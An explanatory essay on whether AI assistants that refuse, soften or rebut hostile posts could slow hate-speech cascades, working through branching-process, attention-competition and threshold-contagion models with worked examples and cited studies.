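# Whether AI assistants can act as firebreaks against the spread of hostile content

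## Hostile content, cascades and what a firebreak would be

An AI assistant is a program, usually running on a large language model, that drafts, summarises, answers or forwards messages for a person. Some assistants now also post messages without anyone approving each one. Whether assistants could slow the spread of hostile content depends on how they behave and on how content moves through networks of people.

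Suppose a post calls a named school nurse a parasite and says that people like her should be driven out of town. Cleo, who also dislikes the nurse, sees it and asks her assistant to write a sharper version and send it to her followers. The assistant may comply, refuse, or write something milder. If it refuses and Cleo drops the idea, her followers don't get the post from her, and those who would have shared her post can't. The idea of assistants as firebreaks depends on preventing those later shares. If many assistants refused such requests, the spread of hostile content might fall by more than the posts they declined to send.

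### Ten people and one post

Hostile content means posts or messages that attack, demean or threaten a person or group, or that urge others to do so. Research definitions are similar. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models as labellers of online comments, counts a Reddit entry as abusive if it attacks, demeans, threatens or expresses hate toward a person, an identity group such as a religion, or a group with a shared affiliation such as a party or a profession. Content can be hostile without rude words. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, Huang (2026) traced posts on the social network Bluesky that targeted trans people, Muslims and diversity programmes. Three of these posts contained no direct slurs or calls to harm, and instead used the language of concern, national security and merit.

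A network consists of nodes (the participants) and ties (the links along which content can travel, such as one person following another). In an example network of ten people, Ana writes the post about the nurse. Ben, Cleo and Dev follow Ana. Eva and Finn follow Cleo, and Ivo follows Dev. Gus and Hana follow Eva, and June follows Ivo. This forms a tree with Ana at the top, three rows of three people below her, and nine ties.

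If everyone who sees the post shares it, nine shares follow. They form a cascade, which is the chain or tree of shares that starts from one post. This cascade has a size of nine shares and a depth of three steps, where depth is the longest path down from Ana. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further shares that one share causes. Cleo's share causes two, Dev's causes one and Ben's causes none. Cascades die out when R is below 1, and some grow without limit in a large network when R is above 1.

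A cascade's shape matters as well as its size. If all nine people had copied the post directly from Ana, the cascade would be star-like. Ana's actual cascade is tree-like because the post passed through several people in turn. Structural virality is one measure of this difference. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) calculates it as the average distance between all pairs of nodes in the cascade. It is 2.8 steps for the tree of ten people and would be 1.8 for a star of ten. Real cascades differ far more. In Huang's data, one hostile cascade of about 2,700 accounts scored 2.2, and a cascade of entertainment commentary scored 14.8.

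A restraining node is a participant who, because of an assistant, does not pass on or escalate hostile content. The person and the assistant count together as one node. Models of spreading use a simpler concept, the blocked node, which is a person who never shares, whatever their contacts do. Karsai (2019) gives the fraction of blocked nodes its own symbol in *Computational Human Dynamics*. Cleo and her assistant differ from a blocked node because she still passes on recipes and bus timetables, and she can press the share button herself.

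### What the firebreak comparison claims

A firebreak is a strip of ground without vegetation. A fire that reaches it has nothing to burn, so the land on the other side is protected without being cleared. The strip can therefore protect more land than it takes up.

If Cleo is the only restraining node in the ten-person network, five shares disappear: her own and those of Eva, Finn, Gus and Hana, who had no other source. If Ben is the restraining node instead, only his own share disappears, because nobody follows him. Averaged over the nine people below Ana, withholding one share removes two, including the one withheld.

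Fire researchers call this ratio leverage. *Global patterns in fire leverage* (Price, Pausas and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the reduction in wildfire area that results from one unit of earlier fire. If deliberately burning one hectare prevents two hectares of wildfire, the leverage is 2. For hostile content, the equivalent is the total fall in hostile shares divided by the number of shares that assistants withheld.

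Measured leverage for fire is lower than the firebreak metaphor suggests. Price and colleagues examined six regions and found a leverage of about 0.9 in Portugal, about 0.3 in an Australian desert, and no evidence of any in the other four (Alberta, Spain, California and South Africa). They added that nobody had yet shown a value above 1. These figures are for earlier fires of every kind, not for carefully placed strips. Price (2012) simulated both scattered patches and long connected barriers in *The drivers of effectiveness of prescribed fire treatment*. The barriers did far better, but gaps in them sharply reduced the benefit, and values above 1 were still hard to reach.

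Purpose-built strips also need crews. *Configurations of fuel break networks influence landscape-level fire-risk in Southern California* (Johnson, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such strips helped to contain 22% to 47% of fires, but almost always failed to limit a fire's size when no crew was present. In some of the paper's own simulations, an unstaffed strip increased the burnt area because the vegetation on it had changed.

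Wildfire never reaches much of the ground that is treated, and Price and colleagues use this to explain why leverage tends to be low where little burns. Assistants have an advantage here, because they withhold a hostile share only once hostile content has arrived and somebody wants to send it on. The ratio therefore starts at 1, the withheld share itself, and rises with every later share that depended on it. It drops below 1 only if people make up for the missing share. The disadvantage of assistants is that they are wherever their users happen to be, which makes them more like scattered patches than a barrier across a post's path.

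### What would count as success

At least four outcomes could justify the name firebreak, and an intervention can achieve one without the others.

The simplest goal for a firebreak is a smaller average cascade. Reducing the number of very large cascades is a separate goal, and it may matter more to someone named in the post. Suppose that of 1,000 hostile posts, 990 get two shares each and ten get 5,000 each, for an average of about 52. Preventing every share of the 990 small posts would lower the average by about two. Halving the shares of the ten large ones would lower it by 25 and spare each of their targets 2,500 shares.

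Third, a firebreak could succeed by slowing the spread. Huang measures speed by the time a cascade takes to reach half its final size, which ranged from 3.7 to 13.7 hours in three hostile cascades. The fastest was not the largest. Delay alone doesn't stop anyone from seeing the post, but it gives moderators and the person under attack time to act before most of the audience has seen it.

The last outcome is fewer hostile replies. Replies are not part of the tree of shares, so an assistant that talks its user out of an insulting reply improves the conversation under a post without changing how far the post spreads.

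### Four things an assistant can do

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) describes software that acts on a person's behalf by editing, extending or writing their messages to others. The paper notes that these tools vary in autonomy, from a mail program that suggests three replies to a system that converses with minimal input from the sender. Autonomy matters for restraint because a sender can easily ignore a suggestion. Within that range, an assistant can restrain hostile content in four ways.

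It can decline to pass the content on. This is the only one of the four that directly removes a share from the cascade, and it is the closest to a firebreak's cleared ground.

An AI assistant can soften a draft. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to polish online comments before sending. It changed "Some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The same model refused to rewrite 7.5% of the comments in the toxicity set, nearly all of them at the hostile end, so the same request can lead to softening or refusal depending on how hostile the draft is. Softening is harder to count as restraint because the message still spreads, and in Chen and Chen's tests the polished text kept almost all the information about its topic and about whether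 the writer's attitude was positive or negative. It counts only when the attack itself is gone. If the new version of Cleo's post still tells people to drive the nurse out, but more politely, it is still hostile content and the number of shares has not fallen.

An assistant can help a user answer hostile content without escalating. When the user is replying, perhaps in anger or as the target, the assistant drafts a response that states a view without returning the insult.

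An assistant can also argue back, by rebutting the post, condemning it or asking its author to see the matter from the other side. Researchers call this counterspeech. It should be distinguished from merely answering, because the two may work differently. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter and found the least subsequent hate after people expressed plain opinions, not necessarily factual ones, without insults. This study of people was observational, and conversations that attract calm replies may differ from others in ways that matching does not remove. There is also experimental evidence on arguing back. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports from a field experiment that appeals to take that perspective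 reduced both hate speech and its amplification.

The definition of effective counterspeech is unsettled. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) lists as possible goals changing the speaker's stance, de-escalating the exchange, supporting the targets, encouraging bystanders to step in and improving the tone of the wider discussion. None of these is measured by counting shares. The United Nations' 2019 plan on hate speech also treated limiting spread and responding to the content as separate tasks. It called for "refusing to amplify it" and, separately, for "countering it with the truth", according to The Shift News' *United Nations declares war on hate speech* (2019). A person or an assistant can do either without the other.

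None of the four is the same as a platform deleting a post or ranking it lower. The European Union's Digital Services Act (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*) uses the term "content moderation" only for what providers of online services do to material that is illegal or breaks their terms, including demotion and removal. Conversely, Hancock and colleagues leave feed ranking out of their definition. A platform's action can also reach much further than an assistant's. If the platform deletes Ana's post at once, none of the nine shares happens, while Cleo's assistant affects only what would have gone through Cleo, not what Ben and Dev do.

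Some designs combine an assistant with moderation. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a system for programmers' forums that explains to a writer why a comment is offensive and offers milder versions next to the original. If the writer insists on the original, the system informs the moderators, and the site may hide the comment from the public by default. That last step is moderation, so any resulting drop in spread would be weak evidence of what assistants could do without a platform's backing.

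### The argument in five premises

We can't tell what will happen to a cascade by watching one assistant refuse one request. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 AI agents, all with the same model and instructions. Each agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post, then decided whether to share it. On one sparse network, a post about gun rights reached half the agents when about 3% of them shared it at the start. On a denser network, it took about 6%. The other three posts in the study spread more easily on the denser network. Because the agents were identical, the differences came from the post and the connections between agents.

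The case for a firebreak therefore needs claims about networks as well as claims about assistants. It has five premises.

1. Assistants handle a sizeable part of the sharing and drafting through which hostile content spreads.
2. When users ask them to write, sharpen or pass on hostile content, assistants decline or soften it.
3. Assistants leave legitimate content alone. Any legitimate content whose spread they reduce along with the hostile content, such as an angry but fair complaint, is collateral.
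4. The shares that assistants stop are ones on which further spread depends, like Cleo's and unlike Ben's.
5. Nobody makes up the lost shares elsewhere. Add a single tie to the network, so that Eva follows Dev as well as Cleo. Cleo's restraint now removes two shares instead of five, because Eva gets the post from Dev and hands it on to Gus and Hana.

Effective restraint, e, is the fraction of would-be hostile shares that assistants actually stop. It depends on how many of those shares go through assistants and how often the assistants hold back. If 40% of those shares went through assistants and the assistants stopped half of them, e would be 0.2. The effect of an e of 0.2 on hostile sharing depends on the network. If every stopped share were like Ben's, hostile sharing would fall by only 20%, which is subtraction rather than a firebreak. If people replaced each stopped share by another route,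 it would not fall at all. Assistants that stopped a fifth of all angry posts, fair or unfair, could meet every condition except the one about legitimate content, because criticism of the powerful would shrink as fast as abuse of the nurse.

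## When each share spreads content independently

In the simplest model of a cascade, called a branching process, a post spreads like a disease in the first days of an outbreak. Each share reaches new people, and each of them independently passes the post on or doesn't. Researchers can use this model to calculate exactly how much a given level of restraint shrinks the average cascade and how much restraint prevents very large ones.

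Real cascades can resemble this model, crude as it is. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed about 47,000 retweet trees from two collections, one about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and one of posts containing web links. In a branching process, late shares cause as many further shares, on average, as early ones. In the referendum trees, shares one step and four steps from the opening post caused further shares in almost the same pattern. The pattern in the web-link trees was similarly stable between ten and forty steps out, but less so near the start, where the sampling had favoured large cascades.

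### Adding up the shares

Branching-process models count the opening post as the first share, so Ana's cascade about the school nurse has ten shares instead of nine. The opening post causes R further shares on average. Each of those causes R more, which makes R² shares two steps from the start, R³ three steps from the start, and so on. The expected size of the cascade is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

When R is below 1, this sum has a finite value, S. The opening post counts for 1, and each of the R shares it directly causes starts a cascade that also has an average size of S. This gives S = 1 + RS, so S = 1/(1 − R). The average cascade has 2 shares when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. When R is 1 or above, the terms don't shrink, so the sum grows without limit.

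If assistants stop a random fraction e of the shares that would have followed the opening post, each share causes R(1 − e) others instead of R. The average size then falls from 1/(1 − R) to 1/(1 − R + Re), a proportional reduction of Re/(1 − R + Re).

When e is 10%, the average falls by 47% if R is 0.9 (from 10 shares to 5.3), but by only 9% if R is 0.5 (from 2 shares to 1.8).

| R | Average size with no restraint | Fall when e = 10% | Fall when e = 20% | Fall when e = 40% |
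|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9% | 17% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 19% | 32% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 47% | 64% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91% | 95% | 98% |

At R = 0.5 the total falls by less than e, because half of all shares are opening posts, which this calculation holds constant. If assistants also declined to write 10% of the opening posts, the total would fall by 18% at R = 0.5 and by 53% at R = 0.9.

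The model also gives a value for leverage, the total fall in hostile shares for each one withheld. Withholding a share also prevents all the later shares it would have led to, so the leverage is 1/(1 − R) whatever the value of e. That is 2 at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9, whereas the highest leverage Price and colleagues found for wildfire was about 0.9. The comparison overstates the advantage of assistants, because a branching process assumes that nobody makes up for a lost share.

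The same formula appears in work on content removal. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled platforms that delete harmful posts after a delay. Deletion prevents the shares that a post would have caused later, so a given delay corresponds to a given e. They calculated that removal after 24 hours would avoid 29% of harmful follow-on posts in Twitter discussions under #climatescam, where R was typically 0.75, and 13% under #americafirst, where it was typically 0.44. The formula implies that removal would stop about 14% of direct follow-on posts under #climatescam and about 20% under #americafirst. The #climatescam discussions would still shrink by more than twice as much, because each post there led to more later posts.

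### Above the critical point

When R is above 1, some cascades grow without limit unless restraint brings R(1 − e) below 1, which requires e to be greater than 1 − 1/R. That threshold is 9% for R = 1.1, 33% for R = 1.5 and 50% for R = 2. Epidemiologists use the same expression for the fraction of a population that must be immune to stop a disease. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target for Current Vaccination* lists 67% for a reproduction number of 3, 80% for 5 and 90% for 10.

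Restraint below this level still makes a large cascade less likely. Even at R = 1.5, many posts die out because the first few people happen not to share them. Let s be the chance that a post does not die out. A cascade dies out only if the chain started by each direct share of the original post also dies out. If the number of direct shares follows a Poisson distribution, as it does when many followers each have the same small chance of sharing, then 1 − s = exp(−Rs). Solving this numerically for R = 1.5 gives the following chances.

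| Effective restraint (e) | R after restraint | Chance of a large cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 1.05 | 0.09 |
| 34% | 0.99 | 0 |

Actual sharing is more uneven than a Poisson distribution. Gleeson and colleagues found in both of their Twitter collections that most retweets cause no further retweets and a few cause very many. *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* sets out the distributions that disease modellers usually use for such cases. With one of them, the geometric distribution, the chance of a large cascade at R = 1.5 is 0.33, and 10% restraint lowers it to 0.26. Unevenness makes large cascades rarer but doesn't move the critical point, which depends only on the average.

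So a small minority of restraining participants has the most influence when R is near 1. Restraint by ten per cent of participants hardly matters at R = 0.5. At R = 1.1, it reduces cascades that could grow without limit to an average of 100 shares. At R = 3, on the Poisson assumption, it lowers the chance of a large cascade only from 0.94 to 0.92. The percentage of assistants that would be "enough" therefore depends on R.

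### Assistants that hold back only some of the time

The same formula covers assistants that only sometimes comply, because e is the fraction of hostile shares that go through assistants multiplied by c, the probability that an assistant stops such a share. Vaccine researchers make the same substitution. According to *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model*, giving a vaccine that fully protects only some recipients is equivalent to giving a perfect vaccine to correspondingly fewer people.

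If assistants stop only a fraction c of the hostile shares they handle, they must handle (1 − 1/R)/c of all hostile shares to end large cascades. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission to Inform Vaccination* likewise divides the immunity threshold by the vaccine's efficacy. At R = 1.5, assistants that stop half would have to handle 67% of hostile shares. Assistants that stop 30% could handle every share and still leave R at 1.05. Similarly, *The use of vaccines to control pathogen spread in pig populations* explains that a partly effective vaccine can't eradicate an infection if the reproduction number stays above 1 even when every pig is vaccinated.

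The substitution fails when people can ask more than once. Suppose an assistant refuses each hostile request with probability one half. If Cleo asks three times, she gets her post with probability seven eighths. If the assistant instead refused half of all users every time, those users would stay blocked however often they asked. Epidemiologists call the corresponding vaccines "leaky" and "all-or-nothing". *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* compared them in simulated epidemics with reproduction numbers between 1 and 3, and all-or-nothing protection reduced the final size of the epidemic more in every scenario. A refusal rate measured on single requests therefore overstates e if users try again.

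The reduction in R also depends on which nodes hold back. The formula assumes each stopped share would have caused R others. If most restraining nodes were like Ben, whom nobody follows, R would fall by less than the fraction e.

### One R for every post

Posts differ in how readily they spread, and a single average doesn't show which posts restraint affects most. Suppose that 90 of 100 hostile posts have an R of 0.5 and the other ten have an R of 0.95. Their average R is 0.545, for which the formula predicts that 10% restraint would reduce sharing by about 11%. The actual reduction would be 39%. Restraint cuts the average cascade of the ten most contagious posts from 20 shares to 6.9, which accounts for almost nine tenths of the total reduction.

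Sreenivasan, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Information Cascades in Feed-based Networks of Users with Limited Attention*, found signs of such differences within a single event. They collected about three million tweets around the 2014 Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Cascades under the advertising hashtag #bestbuds stayed small, as they would with R below 1. The distribution of cascade sizes under #GoHawks, a slogan of one team's fans, resembled that of a process above the critical point.

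When some posts are more contagious than others, the case for assistants is stronger than the average R suggests, provided that assistants restrain the contagious posts as often as the rest. If assistants fail to recognise the most contagious hostile posts, most of the benefit disappears. In the example of 100 posts, if assistants restrained only the 90 less contagious ones, sharing would fall by about 4%.

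### An audience that runs out

A branching process assumes that every share reaches new readers. Real audiences overlap and eventually run out, so epidemiologists use branching processes mainly for the early stages of an outbreak. The assumption matters little for cascades with R well below 1, which end long before they run out of new readers. The susceptible-infected-recovered model, which Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2015) review in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, is a better guide to large cascades because it has a fixed population and people who have recovered can't be infected again.

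In the basic version, where people meet at random, a large outbreak with R = 1.5 reaches 58% of the population. If a tenth of the population never shares, it reaches 42%. Large cascades also become less likely, as in the endless-audience case, with their probability falling from 0.58 to 0.47. Together, these effects lower the expected number of shares by about 42%. Restraint therefore still reduces spread in a limited audience, even when the fraction of people who never share is well below the 33% that would end large cascades.

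*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) tested restraint in a model with more realistic limits on spread, fitted to 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 US election. In the model, a topic becomes more visible as people with many followers post about it, and less visible as the audience saturates and other topics compete. When simulated nudges made everyone share 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% less, total posts fell by 15%, 26%, 40% and 56%, respectively.

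The branching formula gives very similar results with R set to 0.77: 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. Small reductions therefore still compound in a model that includes saturation and competition. The exact numbers are less reliable, because the uncertainty range for the 10% nudge is 18% to 34%, the posts were misinformation, and the researchers could not test their predictions with an experiment on a real platform.

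### The space a withheld post leaves

Competition between posts is a harder problem for the firebreak idea. If Cleo's assistant declines to send the attack on the nurse, Eva sees something else instead, and that could be another hostile post.

There is good evidence that attention is scarce. Gleeson and colleagues compared a model in which every follower is equally likely to retweet with one in which people who follow more accounts are proportionally less likely to retweet any given post. The second model, which limits attention, came closer to the observed pattern in both Twitter collections. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2014), in *Competing for Attention in Social Media under Information Overload Conditions*, reached a similar conclusion from 286 of the most popular messages on the Chinese site Sina Weibo. They point out that users' attention could not double even if every message became twice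 as attractive. A message's spread therefore depends on how attractive it is compared with its rivals, so removing some hostile posts helps the posts that remain.

Gleeson, Ward and colleagues (2013), in *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity*, modelled extreme scarcity by giving each user a screen that holds only one post. At each step, a random user either creates a new post or sends the one on their screen to all their followers, replacing the posts on the followers' screens. When new posts are very rare, a post gains copies at the same average rate as it loses them to rivals. Competition alone therefore keeps every post at the critical point. *The effects of network structure, competition and memory time on social spreading* (2015) shows that this result still holds when users differ in how active they are and can look back at older posts.

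An assistant that held back all content equally would slow everything down but leave hostile posts as competitive as before, even though restraint is most powerful near R = 1. The 2013 paper reports that posts stay at the critical point if followers reject incoming posts at random. Random rejection slows the loss of old posts as much as the gain of new copies.

Restraint does change the balance when it applies only to hostile posts, and a small extension of the model shows by how much. If hostile posts occupy a fraction h of all screens and assistants stop a fraction e of hostile shares, a hostile post gains copies at 1 − e times the old rate. It also loses copies more slowly, at 1 − eh times the old rate, because other hostile posts spread less too. R therefore falls from 1 to (1 − e)/(1 − eh). With e at 10%, R is 0.90 if hostile posts fill 1% of screens, 0.95 if they fill half and 0.99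 if they fill 90%.

Competition therefore removes very little of the benefit on a general platform, where mostly harmless posts fill the freed space, but it removes most of the benefit in a group that posts little except abuse. The relevant h is the fraction of hostile material among the posts that would fill that space. For a user whose feed is weighted towards outrage, it could be far higher than the platform's average.

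A simulation of platform removals is consistent with this. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) modelled about 10,000 accounts with posts competing for space in their feeds, where 1% of the posts were illegal. When the average illegal post disappeared from all feeds within nine hours, the prevalence of illegal posts and the number of people who saw them both fell by roughly 95% or more. Nearly all the posts that replaced them were legal. However, the simulation gave illegal and legal posts equal appeal, so it can't show what happens when users prefer hostile posts.

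Scarce attention doesn't always hold posts at the critical point either. In the model by Sreenivasan and colleagues, users read several recent posts and may forward each one. R stays below 1 if they read only two posts, but it can exceed 1 if they read further back, and the forwarding rate needed for this falls as they read more. Posts stay in the feed until newer ones push them out, so withholding a share gives every post still there slightly more time to be forwarded.

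### Whether exposures are independent

In all of these calculations, each exposure has an independent chance of causing a share. Bak-Coleman and colleagues defend that assumption for retweeting, arguing that a person needs to see a post from only one account to pass it on and that engagement rises almost in proportion to an account's follower count. They accept that people may need several contacts to adopt a belief, but treat sharing as simpler.

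Experimental evidence suggests that exposures don't act independently. In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) used a coordinated group of automated Twitter accounts to try to spread messages among users. A model in which the chance of sharing depended on how many sources a person had seen a message from described the results better than one with independent exposures.

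Whether each share spreads content independently may depend on the subject. *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media* (2021) finds that conversations about music, films and television tend to spread through independent exposures, while political and social controversies tend to need several contacts. The hostile posts Huang traced on Bluesky, about trans people, Muslims and diversity programmes, belong in the second group.

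## When people share only after enough others have

In a complex contagion, people share only after several of their contacts have, which changes how many shares one person's restraint prevents. In the ten-person network, Cleo's restraint prevented only two shares instead of five once Eva also followed Dev, assuming Eva would share after one contact had. If she shares only after two contacts have, Dev's share alone isn't enough, and Cleo's restraint prevents five shares again.

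Eva's threshold, the number of her contacts who must share a post before she does, is two. In some models the threshold is a fraction of a person's contacts instead. People may wait for others because sharing a hostile post carries a social risk, which falls as more people share it.

### One gap in a crowd of 100

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom joins a riot once a certain number of others have. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

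Granovetter then replaced the person with threshold 1 with a second person with threshold 2. Nobody joins the person who broke the window, so the riot consists of one person. The same happens if the person with threshold 1 abstains. If the person with threshold 50 abstains, the riot stops at 50 people, because the next person is waiting for 51. One abstainer chosen at random leaves 49.5 rioters on average, so the leverage is about 50. It is high because each rioter brings in exactly one more, which puts the crowd at R = 1.

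Few groups have evenly spaced thresholds. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) describes ten people, five with a threshold of 0 and five with a threshold of 9. The first five act and the others never do. If one of the first five abstains, the number who act falls only from five to four, a leverage of 1. The average threshold is 4.5, the same as in a group of ten with thresholds from 0 to 9, where everyone acts. The average therefore doesn't show how much restraint would achieve.

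Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If r(t) is the fraction of the crowd rioting at time t and F(x) is the fraction of people with thresholds of x or less, then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. In a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25, the riot stalls at about six people or fewer if the standard deviation is below about 12.2, but almost everyone joins if it is just above that value.

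If a random fraction e of the crowd never riots, the equation becomes r(t + 1) = (1 − e)F[r(t)]. With a standard deviation of 13, it gives nearly 100 rioters when nobody abstains, 90 when 10% abstain, and about five when 20% abstain. Abstention prevents almost all of the riot once it passes about 16%, but below that level it reduces the riot by little more than the number of abstainers.

### Starters fill the gaps

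A gap in the thresholds stops a cascade only if nobody acts before enough others have. Suppose the person with threshold 1 abstains, but an outsider also breaks a window. There are now two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins in, and everyone else follows. In Granovetter's evenly spaced crowd, each outside starter makes up for one abstainer. If ten random people abstain, the riot reaches about eight people on average. With five outside starters it reaches about 54, and with ten, all 90 people who didn't abstain join in.

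Starters can come from within the group. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced exact thresholds with a probability of joining that rises as the crowd approaches a person's threshold. Some people join before their threshold is reached and others hold back after it, with an average error rate of 3%. The researchers drew thresholds for groups of 100 from Granovetter's normal distribution at its critical standard deviation. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the simulated riots spread to nearly everyone and the rest failed. With the added randomness, all of them spread to nearly everyone within about 25 time steps.

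In groups of 1,000, this took only ten steps, because a larger group contains more people who act out of turn. Groups of ten were still unpredictable after 100 steps. Macy and Evtushenko found that random errors carried some cascades across gaps but never stopped one that would otherwise have succeeded.

The same randomness greatly raises the share of people who must abstain. In the example with a standard deviation of 13, it moves the switch from 16% abstaining to roughly 40%. A small group chat, where one missing person may end a quarrel, is a poor guide to how a post spreads among an audience of thousands.

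### Thresholds in a network

People online respond to their own contacts rather than to a whole crowd. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, therefore assumed that someone with k contacts acts once a threshold fraction φ of them has. In a large, sparse random network, the first sharer's contacts are rarely connected to each other, so each of them usually sees only one person sharing. That is enough to make them share if φ is no more than 1/k, and Watts calls such people vulnerable. With a threshold of 0.2, people with five contacts or fewer are vulnerable, and those with six to ten need two contacts to share first.

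A global cascade reaches a sizeable fraction of even a very large network. A single starter can set one off only if vulnerable people form a connected cluster that runs through the network. Watts's test for such a cluster is, in effect, to calculate a reproduction number that counts only vulnerable people.

In a random network where people have z contacts on average, when a post reaches someone along one tie, the number of their other ties follows a Poisson distribution with average z. At a threshold of 0.2, that person shares the post only if they have at most four other ties. The average number of other ties along which the post travels, counting zero for people who don't share, is R = z × Pr[Poisson(z) is at most 3]. Global cascades are possible when R is above 1.

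Global cascades from one starter are possible only when z is between about 1 and about 5.8. Below that range, the network consists of small separate pieces, so a post can't get far. Above it, most people have too many contacts for one of them to make a difference.

Cascade sizes also differ between the two boundaries. Watts found cascades of all sizes near the lower boundary, with small ones by far the most common. Near the upper boundary, nearly all cascades were tiny, but the rare exceptions reached almost the whole network. A community near the upper boundary can therefore ignore many hostile posts and then spread one to almost everyone.

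### How many blocked nodes are enough

Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues (2015), in *Kinetics of social contagion*, added blocked nodes to Watts's model. A random fraction r of people never share, but their contacts still count them when deciding whether enough others have shared. This multiplies R by 1 − r. At a threshold of 0.2, global cascades from one starter become impossible when r exceeds

r = 1 − 1/(z × Pr[Poisson(z) is at most 3]).

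This is the branching process formula, 1 − 1/R, when only vulnerable people pass the post on. The last column of the table shows the requirement if a single exposure always caused a share, so R would equal z.

| Average contacts (z) | R through vulnerable people | Blocked fraction needed at threshold 0.2 | Blocked fraction needed if every exposure causes a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.94 | 48% | 67% |
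| 4 | 1.73 | 42% | 75% |
| 5 | 1.33 | 25% | 80% |
| 5.5 | 1.11 | 10% | 82% |
| 5.7 | 1.03 | 3% | 82% |
| 6 | 0.91 | None | 83% |

At z = 5, 25% is enough instead of 80%. Thresholds lower the requirement because people with many contacts, who would otherwise spread the post furthest, already resist it. Both the 80% and 3% figures are extremes. Few posts persuade everyone who sees them, as the 80% figure assumes, and the 3% figure applies to a network where global cascades are barely possible.

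Restraint below the critical level makes a global cascade less likely but hardly any smaller. With z = 5 and 20% of people blocked, a cascade that takes off still reaches about 78% of the network, which is nearly everyone who isn't blocked. In a branching process near the critical point, by contrast, a little restraint greatly reduces the average cascade size.

Some assistants might only make their users more reluctant to share, for example by asking whether they really want to send a post. *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* (Fazli, Khanjanianpak and Azimi-Tafreshi, 2024) modelled this kind of protection as a higher threshold. Suppose an assistant raises its user's threshold from 0.2 to 0.25, so that someone with five contacts shares only after two of them have, instead of one. At z = 5, ruling out global cascades would require 46% of people to have such an assistant,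 compared with 25% if the assistants refused outright.

In Fazli and colleagues' simulations, agents also chose whether to accept a loss in exchange for protection. When activation did enough harm to make protection attractive, weak protection still left large cascades and strong protection ended them. Intermediate protection could lead to either outcome under the same settings. Once a cascade had collapsed, the agents gave up their protection. People might similarly switch off a cautious assistant after a quiet period, which would leave them exposed to the next hostile post.

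### When thresholds differ

The figures in the table assume that everyone has the same threshold. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, show that if enough people have thresholds close to zero, additional contacts help a cascade instead of suppressing it, and the upper boundary disappears. Both patterns appeared in Baumann and Starnini's simulations of AI agents, where a denser network hindered the spread of one post and helped the other three spread.

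In one distribution that Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal consider, the average threshold can still be 0.2 while about a fifth of people have thresholds below 0.05. R at z = 5 is then 2.6 instead of 1.33, and restraint has to cover 62% of people instead of 25%. R keeps rising towards 4.8 as people gain contacts, and at that level restraint would have to cover 79%. Even an accurate estimate of a community's average threshold would therefore be of little use for working out how many restraining nodes it needed.

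### Many starters at once

The table also assumes one starter or very few. In *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators*, Singh, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2013) simulated networks in which a chosen fraction of people start at once. For every threshold below 1, they found that a global cascade follows once the fraction of starters exceeds a critical value. The more contacts people have, the closer this value gets to the threshold itself. In a fully connected group with a threshold of 0.2, about 20% of people must start to set off a global cascade.

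In sparse networks, the share of starters needed for a global cascade can be far smaller. Singh and colleagues also used an approximation that treats the network as a branching tree, which can also be applied when some people are blocked. For z = 5 and a threshold of 0.2, the table gives a critical blocking level of 25%. With 30% blocked, one random starter per 4,000 people is enough to set off a global cascade. With 50% blocked, it takes about one per 100, and the cascade then reaches about 38% of the network.

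A post that spreads only from follower to follower may have just one starter, but one that thousands of strangers find through a hashtag or a recommended feed has starters throughout the network. The low percentages in the table offer little protection against a post with that many starters.

Karampourniotis and Sreenivasan (2015) found in *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators* that the sharp switch disappears when people's thresholds vary widely enough. The size of a cascade then rises smoothly with the number of people who start it. In such a population, each small increase in restraint would reduce spread slightly, with no percentage at which the firebreak suddenly starts to work.

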